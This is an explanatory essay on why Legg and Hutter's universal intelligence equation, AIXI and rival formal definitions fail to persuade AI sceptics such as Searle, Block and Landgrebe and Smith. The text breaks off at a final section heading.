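# Why mathematical definitions of intelligence fail to persuade AI sceptics

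## What a mathematical definition of intelligence says, and who doubts that machines can have it

A mathematical definition of intelligence is an equation that gives any agent, whether a person, an animal or a computer program, a score for how well it does across many different tasks. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have proposed several. The best known is universal intelligence, which Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, computer scientists now at Google DeepMind, published in full in 2007. They wanted to measure humans, dogs, flies, robots and programs with no body on a single scale.

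*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report that Legg and Hutter co-wrote, still uses the equation as the theoretical anchor for its concepts of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a machine with broad abilities at the human level or above) and of systems far beyond that, though the report does not use the score literally. But people still disagree about whether machines can be intelligent at all. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) finds that no existing definition is widely accepted, and writers who think machine intelligence is impossible are still publishing their case. Why the equation fails to persuade them depends partly on what it contains and partly on what they doubt.

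### From seventy definitions to one sentence

Legg and Hutter started by collecting about 70 existing informal definitions in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007). Of these, 18 came from dictionaries, encyclopedias and groups of experts, 35 from individual psychologists and 18 from AI researchers, including Legg and Hutter themselves. The psychologist W. F. Dearborn called intelligence "the capacity to learn or to profit by experience". Lewis Terman, who adapted the first modern intelligence test for American use, called it "the ability to carry on abstract thinking". The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky called it "the ability to solve hard problems".

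Some features recur in definitions of intelligence. Intelligence belongs to an individual that interacts with its surroundings, it involves succeeding at some goal, and it depends on coping when the goals and surroundings change. Legg and Hutter combined these features in one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

Of the 18 dictionary and group definitions, 12 mention understanding or comprehension, but none of the 18 from AI researchers does. Legg and Hutter's one-sentence definition also leaves it out. They regarded learning and understanding as implicit, since an agent needs such capacities to succeed in many environments. A reader who thinks understanding is more than success will object before reaching the mathematics. Legg and Hutter granted that it is hard to call any one definition objectively correct. In *A Formal Measure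 of Machine Intelligence* (2006), they conceded that some researchers would dispute theirs, but thought that even those researchers would want machines with a general capacity to succeed.

### The formula, step by step

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, turned the sentence into an equation one piece at a time.

An *agent*, written π, is anything that chooses actions. Formally, it is a rule that takes the whole history of the interaction and gives a probability for each possible next action. The agent can be a program or a person pressing keys. An *environment*, written μ, is whatever the agent interacts with. It receives each action and returns an observation and a *reward*, a number between 0 and 1.

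The reward stands in for the word "goals". One can explain a goal to a person but not to a dog, and some machines may not understand language either. So Legg and Hutter used rewards, as animal trainers do. The agent always aims to collect reward, and the environment determines what earns it. In one of their examples, someone tosses two 50-cent coins and the player guesses how many will land heads. A correct guess wins both coins. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to guess one head every time, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player eventually notices and changes the guess.

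The next part of the definition is a score for an agent in a single environment, based on the rewards it earns there. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round, while another explores for 80 rounds at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 in every round after that. After 100 rounds the first agent leads by about 90 to 36, but after 1,000 rounds the explorer leads by 936 to about 900. Which agent is better depends on how much one cares about the distant future, and Legg and Hutter did not want a definition with an adjustable parameter for that. So they admitted only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. Such an environment itself determines how much early and late rewards count. In one of their examples, the most an agent can earn in round k is 2^(−k), so each round is worth half as much as the one before. The agent's value in an environment, written V(π,μ),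 is its expected total reward there, which lies between 0 and 1.

Legg and Hutter took the "wide range" of environments to be all *computable* environments, meaning those whose probabilities a computer program could calculate given enough time. These include games of chance, because a program can calculate the odds of a coin toss even though it cannot predict the result. Legg and Hutter saw no evidence that the physical universe falls outside this set.

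There are infinitely many such environments, so they cannot all have the same weight in an average. Legg and Hutter gave more weight to the simpler ones, citing Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. IQ tests also reward this preference. Asked for the next number in the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, people answer 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers and then gives 58. An agent in unfamiliar surroundings likewise has many hypotheses that fit what it has seen. If simple environments count for more, agents that bet on simple hypotheses will do better on average. However, *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes the measure but rejects Occam's razor as a motivation for it.

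An environment is simple, in the exact sense used here, if a short program describes it. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the object on a chosen universal computer, the *reference machine*. (A different reference machine gives somewhat different lengths, and so can change the scores.) A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it by repeating one step. Printing a typical random string of the same length takes a program about as long as the string itself.

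Complexity in this sense is different from difficulty, since an intricate environment that gives the full reward whatever the agent does is complex but easy. Legg and Hutter still weight environments by complexity because Occam's razor applies to models of the world, including the parts that don't affect reward.

The weight of an environment is 2^(−K(μ)), so each extra bit of program length halves it. Putting the pieces together gives the universal intelligence of an agent, written Υ (the Greek letter upsilon):

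Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π,μ)

The sign Σ means a sum over all the computable environments that meet the limit on total reward. Each environment adds the agent's expected reward there, multiplied by the environment's weight. Because the equation leaves out the agent's inner workings, it is a *functional definition*, one that defines intelligence by what a system does.

### A worked example

A sum over just three environments shows how the measure behaves. Suppose environments A, B and C have complexities of 3, 5 and 10 bits. A specialist has mastered C but does badly in A and B, while a generalist does fairly well in A and B but badly in C.

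| Environment | K (bits) | Weight | Specialist's V | Weighted | Generalist's V | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.12500 | 0.1 | 0.0125 | 0.6 | 0.0750 |
| B | 5 | 0.03125 | 0.1 | 0.0031 | 0.5 | 0.0156 |
| C | 10 | 0.00098 | 1.0 | 0.0010 | 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| Total | | | | 0.017 | | 0.091 |

The generalist scores more than five times as high as the other agent. Its whole lead comes from the weighting, because each agent's unweighted scores add up to 1.2 and equal weights would have produced a tie. C has 1/128 of the weight of A, so complete mastery of C adds about as much to the total as an extra 0.008 of reward in A. Anyone who thinks C is the task that really requires intelligence will ask why it counts for so little, and the only answer is the argument from Occam's razor.

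Legg and Hutter also give a low rating to a real specialist, Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. It would have a very low Υ because it can only play chess. They place it below a crude learning program that keeps a table of what it observed, what it did and what reward followed. This program takes the action that has brought the most reward so far nine times in ten, and otherwise acts at random. Its score rises if it can remember two steps instead of one, because it can then master an environment that rewards alternating between two actions. The score rises again if it can also plan two steps ahead. In their example of a playground slide, resting at the bottom brings a small reward, climbing brings none, and sliding down brings a much larger one, so a program that looks only at the next reward will hardly ever climb.

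They argued for these rankings from the form of the equation and did not calculate any scores. They were more cautious about people. Because much of the human brain is specialised for the human senses, they thought a person might not score far above some machine-learning programs.

### The agent at the top of the scale

AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter described in 2000, has the highest possible Υ. He and Legg later derived the measure from it. AIXI treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about which environment it is in. Its *prior*, the probability it gives each hypothesis before any evidence, uses the same simplicity weighting as Υ. After each observation it updates these probabilities, then takes the action with the highest expected future reward across all the remaining hypotheses. Genewein and colleagues explain that it needs no separate rule for exploring, because usefully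 reducing its uncertainty raises the reward it can expect later. Since AIXI is also a way of learning, the fair comparison among current systems is with a language model's design together with its training procedure. A finished model should be compared with an AIXI that has seen the same data.

AIXI is optimal on the weighted average, so no agent has a higher Υ, though another agent can beat it in a particular environment. Researchers once made the stronger conjecture that AIXI would eventually act optimally in any computable environment. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), this is false, because AIXI may never do so if its prior is badly chosen. AIXI is also only theoretical, because no computer can run it.

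### Definition, test and proof

Legg and Hutter said explicitly that they were offering a definition of machine intelligence, not a practical test of it. A definition states what a word means, while a test estimates how well a given thing fits the definition. Showing that anything fits the definition at all takes further evidence, such as a proof. For example, "the largest prime number" can be defined exactly even though no such number exists.

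Legg and Hutter compare their definition of intelligence to one standard definition of randomness, under which an infinite sequence is random if it has no significant regularity of any kind. Nobody can check for every possible regularity, so people run a set of statistical tests, and a sequence with some deeper pattern may pass them all. Legg and Hutter conclude that one should keep the definition and look for better tests. If someone defined randomness as passing a particular set of tests, anyone could defeat the definition by constructing a patterned sequence that passes them.

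A test of universal intelligence would put an agent through a large random sample of simulated environments and weight its results by their complexity. It would also need a substitute for K, which no program can compute exactly. One candidate depends on both a program's length and its running time. The C-Test, which the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo developed from the late 1990s, is a similar, earlier test of a narrower ability. It consists of letter sequences with a calculated complexity. The sequence a, d, g, j (next letter m) rates 9, and harder ones rate 12 or 14. People have taken the test, and Legg and Hutter found the results intuitively reasonable. They objected that it measures only prediction, in a setting where the test-taker's actions don't affect what happens next.

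Hutter constructed AIXI in a way that provably gives it the maximal Υ, and a sceptic about machines has no reason to dispute the mathematics. But AIXI exists only in theory. The proof does not show how high any machine that people could build would score, or whether a high score would amount to intelligence.

### What the sceptics doubt

People who deny that machines can be intelligent reject different steps of a short argument that the philosopher David Chalmers sets out in *The Singularity* (2010) for the coming of artificial intelligence. The argument has three steps: the human brain is a machine; people will one day be able to emulate it, which means simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its patterns of behaviour; and if they do, the result will be an artificial intelligence.

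**Performance is not intelligence.** Some sceptics reject the last step. They grant, at least for the sake of argument, that a machine might do everything a person does, but deny that this would make it intelligent. Chalmers places the philosophers John Searle and Ned Block in this group. Searle claims that a system could use a language flawlessly without understanding a word of it. Block imagines a machine that holds a conversation by looking up its replies in a gigantic table. He claims only that this machine would not be intelligent, and allows that one that worked differently might be. More recently, the philosopher Edward Feser (2026) compared a definition that a mere simulation of intelligence would satisfy to a miner's definition of gold as "a yellow metal". Pyrite would pass too, so the miner cannot use that definition to show that he has found gold, even if he has.

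This doubt is as old as researchers' usual description of AI as the attempt to make machines do things that would require intelligence if people did them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* points out that this wording avoids the question of whether doing such things indicates intelligence when a machine does them. Chalmers openly avoids the question too, by stipulating that intelligence, for his argument, is a matter of behaviour alone. He reasons that machines with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were truly intelligent.

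**No machine can perform well enough.** Other sceptics reject one of the earlier steps. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued from Gödel's theorem, a result about the limits of formal proof, that human minds surpass any machine. The physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus held that no computational machine can emulate human thinking, though Chalmers notes that both left open whether another kind of physical mechanism could. The fullest recent statement is Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith's *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2025), which maintains that AGI is impossible for mathematical reasons. They argue that human intelligence is a capability of a complex dynamic system, the brain and central nervous system, and that nobody can model such a system mathematically in a way that lets it operate inside a computer. Someone who holds a view like this could accept Υ as a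 fair definition and predict that no computer will ever score as high as a person.

An *in-principle sceptic* holds, on either of these grounds, that no machine, or no computer program, can be intelligent. Some rely on both. Simon (2023), reviewing the first edition of Landgrebe and Smith's book, describes a chapter that criticises the idea of intelligence as the pursuit of reward. That criticism would count against Υ whatever computers could do.

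A *sceptic about present methods* grants that machine intelligence is possible but doubts that current systems have it or are on the way to it. Chalmers was one in 2010. He thought that all the in-principle objections failed and that human-level AI before 2100 was more likely than not. But he would have been surprised to see it within three decades, because he thought nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. Some people who build the systems still hold a milder form of this doubt. Genewein and colleagues think that current methods might reach well beyond the human level, but they list weaknesses in continual learning, very long tasks and robust planning, and they do not rule out that more fundamental shortcomings will appear.

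Better engineering can remove doubts about present methods without anyone settling what intelligence is. The puzzle about definitions concerns the in-principle sceptics, who would not all react alike to a machine with a very high Υ. Landgrebe and Smith would have to give up their prediction or dispute the measurement. Searle's argument would be unaffected, because it already assumes a machine that performs perfectly.

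## The case for defining intelligence by an equation

Legg and Hutter devised their equation for a field that was trying to build intelligent machines without having agreed on what would count as one. They were not trying to convert people who think that no machine can be intelligent. The best arguments for an equation are about what a field in that position needs.

### A target for research

In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter (2012) calls the lack of agreement about intelligence the key problem in AI. He thinks it has led to circular arguments and held up progress, and that a formal definition would let researchers compare their approaches rigorously. He points to mathematics, where Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in the informal idea of a set, which unsettled the whole subject until mathematicians agreed on formal axioms. He adds that energy, temperature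 and infinity were also vague ideas before they were formalised. Hutter lists only formalisations that worked, so his examples show what a good definition can do but not how often such attempts succeed.

François Chollet, then at Google, made a similar argument in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He observed that AI had succeeded mainly at narrow tasks, and suggested that this was because researchers could state their goal precisely only for such tasks. Without an explicit definition of general intelligence, they fell back on unstated assumptions. He saw these assumptions in the field's long fascination with beating people at board games and video games.

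Legg and Hutter also wanted a definition that did not depend on human beings. An IQ score only ranks a person against other people, so it would mean little for machines whose abilities differ by many orders of magnitude and change with each advance in technology. IQ tests also rely on the assumption that the test-taker is not just a collection of specialised routines. A program assembled from separate routines for number sequences, shapes and verbal analogies might get a respectable IQ and be next to useless at anything else. A machine passes the Turing test if judges can't tell its typed conversation from a person's, so it can improve its chances by faking typing errors and slow arithmetic. At least one human has failed such a test, because a judge thought nobody could know so much about Shakespeare.

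More recent attempts to define machine intelligence by the human level have the same problem. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) calls "human-level" a sociological comparison rather than a definition, since people differ widely and there is no agreement on which tasks to include or how to combine the results. People also become more capable as their tools improve. To keep the standard fixed, Genewein and colleagues compare a superintelligence with tens of thousands of experts working together on one problem for ten years, using only the technology of 2010.

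A sceptic may reply that intelligence is a human trait, so a definition that leaves humans out defines something else. Hutter grants that a model of human intelligence will probably be messy. But he thinks that ideal rational behaviour captures the essence of intelligence and that a simple formula can describe it. He mentions the rule z → z² + c, which produces endlessly intricate fractal images when a computer applies it repeatedly. This example shows that simple rules can have complicated results, but it leaves open whether intelligence is one of them.

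Another complaint is that Υ is useless because nobody can compute it. Legg and Hutter reply that randomness also has a clean definition and only rough tests. They criticise W. D. Smith's definition of intelligence on similar grounds, because it includes only problems a computer can solve reasonably quickly. If a breakthrough let machines solve harder problems as well, those machines would surely be more intelligent, but they would not count as more intelligent under Smith's definition.

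An exact definition also lets critics object to a specific part of it. For instance, the objection to Occam's razor in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* concerns one factor in the formula, the weights. Someone who shares the objection could keep the rest of the formula and choose different weights.

This is a good case for giving researchers an equation, and its most modest version is the most convincing. An agent with a high Υ would do well in most simple environments, which would be useful whatever anyone called it. Legg and Hutter say that the measure is meaningful "independent of whether or not one considers it to be a measure of intelligence". Hutter would settle for a formalism close enough to intelligence to serve as a substitute. But a substitute gives people who doubt that machines can be intelligent no reason to change their minds. To persuade them,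 the equation would have to capture what they mean by "intelligence". Legg and Hutter also make this bolder claim, saying they believe that the equation captures the concept of machine intelligence "in the broadest reasonable sense".

### How audiences reacted

Legg and Hutter presented the measure in posters at several conferences and in a 30-minute talk, and their 2007 paper describes the responses. Most people were sceptical at first but ended up "generally enthusiastic", even if they kept a few reservations. The most common criticism was that the definition was obviously false. The people who made it seemed to believe that nobody could define intelligence with an equation, and they were also the least willing to listen to a ten-minute explanation. None of them gave a concrete reason, even when one of the two researchers chased an objector out of the conference centre and down the street,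 begging for one.

The next most common criticism was that the definition was obviously true and everybody knew it already. These listeners thought Legg and Hutter had only redescribed reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards. Legg and Hutter conceded that the equation follows fairly directly for anyone who accepts that framework, but replied that nobody had put the pieces together before and that one still has to argue that the result deserves to be called intelligence. They argued that it does because it drew on experts' informal definitions, ranks simple agents sensibly and is connected with AIXI.

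Legg had described the objectors similarly two years earlier, in an interview for a French magazine. *Measuring the intelligence of a machine* (Fievet, 2005) quotes him as saying that some people think a formula cannot define intelligence and conclude that this one must be wrong. Legg called this "more a position of principle rather than a specific criticism" and described the general response as "very positive". The article also repeats Blay Whitby's more guarded comment to *New Scientist* that there would be objections, but it was a good start.

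By 2012 Hutter was complaining that it had become acceptable in the field to say that general intelligence can't be formally defined, even in principle. He thought that calling something impossible without strong evidence was close to unscientific. He explained this by saying that the subject is old, difficult and politically charged, that people who build narrow applications don't need a definition, and that computer scientists mostly care about algorithms, not philosophical foundations. He also accused pessimists of creating a "defense mechanism" against the idea of a simple formal theory. Hutter offers no evidence for these guesses about people's motives, though they may be fair.

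This is weak evidence about why sceptics resist. The inventors' anecdote gives no numbers and describes audiences who had chosen to attend, and some of the enthusiasm may have been politeness. At most, it shows that a minority rejected the project without hearing the case for it.

It is also unclear how many of the people in these stories doubted that machines could be intelligent. One can think that no equation defines intelligence and still expect machines to have it. Marvin Minsky, who spent his career trying to build intelligent machines, is a source for the charge that people who look for neat principles behind intelligence suffer from "physics envy". Hutter conflates the two doubts when he follows his complaint about definitions by remarking that there are no convincing arguments against the feasibility of AGI.

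No one appears to have tested whether a formal definition of intelligence changes sceptics' minds. Researchers would have to ask people whether a machine could be intelligent, show some of them the definition and the others something else, and then ask again.

People who engaged with the details had more specific worries. Hutter's website has a page of unsigned mailing-list posts, *AGI Mail-archiv (excerpt on AIXI)*, in which one admirer calls the work great but "subtly misleading". Another post describes a cut-down AIXI that finds the best program up to a fixed length by trying them all, which the writer thinks is more exciting in theory than in practice. Supporters of exact definitions also disagree with each other about computing resources.

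### Rival definitions

Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, agrees that AI needs a careful definition of intelligence but proposes a different one. *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, 2019) defines intelligence as a system's capacity to adapt to its environment "while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". Wang states the definition in words but applies it strictly. The system must have limited speed and memory, and it must face new tasks that can arrive at any moment, under time pressure, and for which it may have no ready method. It therefore can't rely on fixed procedures or consider every possibility. Wang treats fixed abilities, such as an animal's instinct or an ordinary program's algorithm, as the opposite of intelligence, but accepts that they may well work better in a stable environment.

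Legg and Hutter consider resource limits in a definition of intelligence "either superfluous, or wrong". If every possible agent has limited resources, the definition need not mention the limits. If someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computing, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They add that a rat with human-level abilities would not count as more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. They treat efficiency, or getting the most intelligence from each unit of computation, as a separate goal.

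Wang replies that every intelligence test has a time limit, stated or implied. He also points out that people don't usually consider it intelligent to go through every possibility and pick the best, which is basically what AIXI does. The rat example doesn't answer this objection, which is about how a system reaches its answers, not the size of its brain. Legg and Hutter seem to share some of Wang's intuition, since they remark, when explaining how hard intelligence is to define, that even chess can largely be reduced to brute-force search.

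Their view that only inputs and outputs matter is compatible with Wang's position on time. *On a Functional Definition of Intelligence* (Sritriratanarak and Garcia, 2023) combines the two by requiring a system to plan "in a timely manner", since a system with unlimited time could find the best plan by brute force alone.

Chollet objects to measuring intelligence by skill at all, because developers can raise a system's skill as much as they like with built-in knowledge or training data. He therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns what it already knows and has experienced into skill at new tasks. Playing chess well is good evidence of intelligence in a person, who must have learned the game using abilities that also work elsewhere, but not in a chess program. For this reason Chollet partly defends the critics who said "that's not thinking" each time a machine mastered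 something new. He thinks people who accuse these critics of changing their standard are mistaking the programmers' intelligence for the program's.

The distinction matters in practice. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of results on the puzzle benchmark that Chollet designed to go with his definition, reports systems with similar accuracy that differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency. Υ penalises slow learning, since a slow learner loses reward while it learns, but it makes no deduction for knowledge an agent already has when measurement begins. The two approaches come closer if one scores a model's design and training procedure instead of the finished model, as Genewein and colleagues recommend for comparisons with AIXI. Even then, knowledge that the designers built in counts in the agent's favour under Υ.

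Chollet's definition has its own mathematics. One part of it, the generalisation difficulty of a task, measures how far the task goes beyond the training. It compares the shortest program that solves the task with the shortest program that does best in training:

difficulty = K(solution, given the training program) / K(solution)

The numerator is the length of what is still missing from the training program. A result near 0 means training supplied almost everything, and a result of 1 means it supplied nothing.

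Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, shows how much this fraction depends on the reference machine. If the two lengths are 1 bit and 100 bits on one machine, the task's difficulty is 1/100. On another machine, where both lengths are a million bits greater, the same task has a difficulty of 1,000,001/1,000,100, or almost 1. Gurevich likes the idea of skill-acquisition efficiency but finds the formalisation unconvincing, and notes that Chollet proves no theorems with it.

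Hernández-Orallo's C-Test, the letter-sequence test, is based on the view of some psychologists that intelligence is the ability to deal with complexity. If so, the most complex questions are the hardest, and a researcher can calculate how hard each one is. One item, with a complexity of 10, asks for the missing letter in a, x, _, v, w, t, u. The answer is y, because after the first letter the sequence runs in pairs (x y, v w, t u), each starting two letters earlier in the alphabet than the last. Every item has one explanation that is much simpler than the alternatives. This settles the right answer and makes the test less sensitive to the choice of reference machine. In 2007 Legg and Hutter knew of no other formal definition that had produced a usable test.

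The list of definitions keeps growing. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) bases its definition on analogy and treats Legg and Hutter's sentence as a description of reinforcement learning and goal-directed decisions. Researchers also disagree about whether a definition should leave humans out. Chollet wants to measure human-like intelligence, so he built his benchmark on assumptions as close as possible to the knowledge people are born with.

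### Whether the equation captures the ordinary concept

Wang judges definitions by four criteria from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's account of *explication*, which means replacing a vague everyday concept with a precise one that serves some purpose better. The new concept should be similar to the old one, exact, fruitful and simple. Wang admires the exactness and simplicity of Legg and Hutter's definition and doesn't call it wrong, but he objects that they can't ignore similarity and fruitfulness. He also admits that the criteria conflict and that researchers weigh them subjectively.

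No agent is more intelligent than AIXI on Legg and Hutter's scale, but AIXI isn't intelligent at all by Wang's definition, because it has unlimited resources. Each side appeals to ordinary judgement, one with the rat and the other with exhaustive search, and both seem to be right about it, because people sometimes judge intelligence by results and sometimes by how someone got them. Wang's definition has the opposite weakness to Υ. A reply to him, *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, suggests giving more weight to success at tasks, to bring the definition closer to how people speak of animals and human experts.

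Chen groups Legg and Hutter's definition with Wang's and considers it among the closest to a consensus. That is fair to the one-sentence versions, which both describe coping with an environment, but Legg and Hutter disagree with Wang about AIXI.

Some computer scientists doubt that any formal definition could fit the broad, everyday concept of intelligence. Leslie Valiant, who won the Turing Award, told Gurevich that it is hard to argue that any model corresponds well to that concept. He thinks people who propose a model should instead say which important phenomenon it captures. An experiment could not choose the right definition either, because, as Sritriratanarak and Garcia point out, researchers need an agreed definition before they can run one. Rapaport (2020), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, describes Wang's definition as only a theory of what intelligence is. The same seems true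 of Υ, and a person can reject a theory of intelligence without misusing the word "intelligence".

So the claim that the equation captures the ordinary concept of intelligence is too strong. Υ captures one part of it, success across many kinds of task, and leaves out much of what Wang and Chollet care about. Sceptics who reject Υ as the meaning of "intelligence" agree with some specialists, including some who are trying to build intelligent machines. But the specialists' objections don't support the view that machines can't be intelligent, because none of their definitions excludes machines. Wang is designing a reasoning program, NARS, to satisfy his.

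Wang thinks most people will doubt that a general principle can define intelligence until someone uses that principle to build a system that is widely acknowledged as intelligent.

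## The objection that performance is not intelligence

Sceptics such as Searle regard intelligence as what normally produces good performance, not as the performance itself. If they are right, a functional definition leaves out intelligence, and a high Υ doesn't show that an agent is intelligent.

In the 1980s the philosopher John Haugeland compared two kinds of artificial diamond. A simulated diamond, such as cut glass, only looks like a diamond. A synthetic diamond is made in a laboratory but consists of the same crystalline carbon as a mined diamond, so it is a real diamond. Artificial intelligence could be artificial in either sense. Gemmologists can tell the two kinds apart because they know what diamonds consist of. The two sides of the dispute over AI have no agreed account of what intelligence consists of, so they have mostly argued about imaginary examples.

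### A machine that looks up its answers

The most difficult example for a functional definition of intelligence is a machine that looks up all its answers in a table. The AI pioneer John McCarthy mentioned the idea in 1956, and Block gave the first thorough analysis in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He argues that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal processing that produces it. By "intelligent" he means having thought or reason at all, whereas Υ measures intelligence by degree.

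Block starts by improving the view he wants to refute. Alan Turing proposed the Turing test as a replacement for the question of whether machines can think, but human judges are easy to fool. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a program of about 200 lines that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words, and his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately. Block's improved version therefore has no judge, and defines conversational intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly to anything anyone might say. He specifies a capacity because a person who is paralysed or pretending to be stupid still has that capacity.

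He then imagines a machine with this capacity. Two people can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour, so a huge team of programmers records every one in which the second speaker's remarks make sense, perhaps by working out what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When someone types a sentence, A, the machine randomly picks a recorded conversation that begins with A and types its second sentence, B. If the person answers with C, the machine finds a conversation that begins A, B, C and types its fourth sentence. It can do this for an hour on any subject, but Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster".

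The argument has three premises:

1. If intelligence is simply the capacity to respond sensibly, then anything that could possibly have this capacity would be intelligent.
2. The look-up machine could possibly exist, and it would have the capacity.
3. The look-up machine would not be intelligent.

It follows that intelligence is not simply the capacity to respond sensibly.

Block supports the third premise by pointing out that the machine only repeats other people's thoughts. If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. He compares the machine to a man called Jones who plays chess against two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. Jones seems to be a genius until people find out how he does it. Block uses this case to answer the charge that he is giving "intelligent" a new meaning. He says people already accept that a performance can be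 misleading.

He doesn't think a machine has to work like a human brain to be intelligent. Martians with a very different psychology could be intelligent, he argues, and denying it would be chauvinism. But he can't say exactly what the table is missing. He calls it a "richness" of processing that may involve general principles of learning and problem solving.

Block extends the argument from conversation to a robot's whole behaviour, on the grounds that an intelligent being's senses might distinguish only finitely many inputs in a finite time. Legg and Hutter accept that someone could challenge their measure in the same way. In fact a table could have almost the highest possible Υ. No environment pays more than 1 in total, so an agent's expected reward after a late enough round is tiny, and a finite list of environments carries nearly all the weight. Suppose that the environments left off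 the list have a combined weight of 0.001, and that in each environment on the list AIXI's expected reward after some round T is at most 0.001. Now take a table of what AIXI would do after every possible history of up to T rounds. Because all the weights together come to no more than 1, this table's score would be at most 0.002 below AIXI's. (The table is finite as long as the possible actions, observations and rewards are.)

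### Whether the table is a fair case

No one could build such a table. Block put the number of conversations at around 10^1500, more than there are particles in the universe. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, tried to keep the table small by limiting the judge to 500 characters at a time and mostly to common words. He still counted about 10^367 possible inputs at a single turn, and about 10^17,500 points in the whole table where the machine must reply.

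Block answers that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and a coherent counterexample can refute such a claim. It wouldn't refute the weaker claim that any machine that converses well in the actual world will be intelligent. McDermott says that Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot think Turing claimed no more than this.

Legg and Hutter can't object to the table's size, because they meant their definition to cover every possible agent, and AIXI can't run on any computer either. Wang could object, because his definition requires limited resources. Block considers a similar condition, which would exclude machines whose searches grow exponentially as the task gets longer. He replies that anyone who adds such a condition has already agreed with him that internal processing matters.

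McDermott's more ambitious reply is that the table might be intelligent after all. He starts with a program that models a person accurately and has the corresponding beliefs and thoughts. Programmers often use automatic tools that make a program run faster without changing what it does. One such tool replaces a loop, which repeats a step, with separate instructions for each repetition. If a conversation can last only an hour, repeated changes of this kind would eventually turn the whole program into a gigantic list of instructions equivalent to Block's table. The program would behave the same way throughout, and McDermott sees no plausible point at which it would stop being intelligent.

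This argument makes Block's third premise less obvious but doesn't refute it, because a gradual change can remove a property without an exact point at which it disappears. A man who loses his hair one strand at a time still ends up bald. Block could say that each change similarly replaces some thinking with some storage, until only storage is left.

The argument also assumes that a computer model of a person could have mental states. Block allows that a machine could be intelligent, so the argument has some force against him. A sceptic who denies this in principle would reject the assumption. McDermott admits that if every computational model of the mind must fall short, a program that passed Turing's test would not be intelligent.

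For real machines, the size of Block's table helps the functionalist. No real computer could hold the complete table, so a computer that converses well about everything must be using a more general method. This rules out Block's way of faking intelligence, but there might be other ways that fit inside a computer.

### The Chinese room

John Searle's objection applies to every program, however it works. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he attacks what he calls strong AI, the view that a computer with the right program literally understands things and that the program explains how people understand them. He does not object to weak AI, which treats computers as tools for studying the mind.

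His main example was a program from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned and storms out without paying. When people are asked whether he ate the hamburger, they infer that he didn't. Schank's program could give the same kind of answer because it contained general information about restaurants. Some researchers concluded that it understood the stories.

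Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him which Chinese symbols to send out in response to others, and he identifies the symbols only by their shapes. Without his knowing it, the people outside are sending in stories and questions, and he is sending back answers. The rules are so good that his answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word. His argument is roughly this:

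1. Running a program consists of manipulating symbols according to their shapes.
2. A person could run any program for answering questions in Chinese and still not understand Chinese.
3. A computer running the same program would have nothing relevant to understanding that the person lacks.

Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding. A program that learned and solved problems might satisfy Block, but Searle would still deny that it understood anything just by running. However, he regards the brain as a machine and thinks that another machine with the same causal powers could also think.

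Strictly, the Chinese room argument is about understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* gives its narrow conclusion as that programming a computer might make it seem to understand language but could not make it really understand. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* presents a further step, from the lack of meaning to the lack of real thought or intelligence. Someone could accept the first conclusion and still call the system intelligent because of what it can do.

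The most common reply is that Searle is only one part of a system that also includes the rules and the paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. He adds that the reply "begs the question" because its defenders insist without argument that the system must understand.

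That complaint is fair, but Searle's third premise also needs support. McDermott thinks the Chinese room depends on the common mistake of imagining one part of a computer as a person and then assuming that the whole computer understands exactly what that person would. In the room, Searle does the processor's job, and functionalists don't claim that the processor understands anything. Having Searle memorise the rules doesn't obviously change this, because people are not aware of everything going on in their own heads.

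A functionalist can even agree that Searle doesn't understand Chinese, and explain this by his behaviour. If a note in Chinese warned that the building was on fire, Searle might follow the rules, send out a polite reply and stay in his chair, whereas a note in English would send him running for the door. Understanding English therefore affects his behaviour in ways that following the rules for Chinese does not. A functionalist might then suggest that a robot controlled by the program would understand Chinese if it also ran for the door. Searle replies that signals from the robot's cameras would reach him as more symbols that mean nothing to him. At this point each side is relying on its original judgement about whether the whole system could understand.

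### Feser's argument from how computers work

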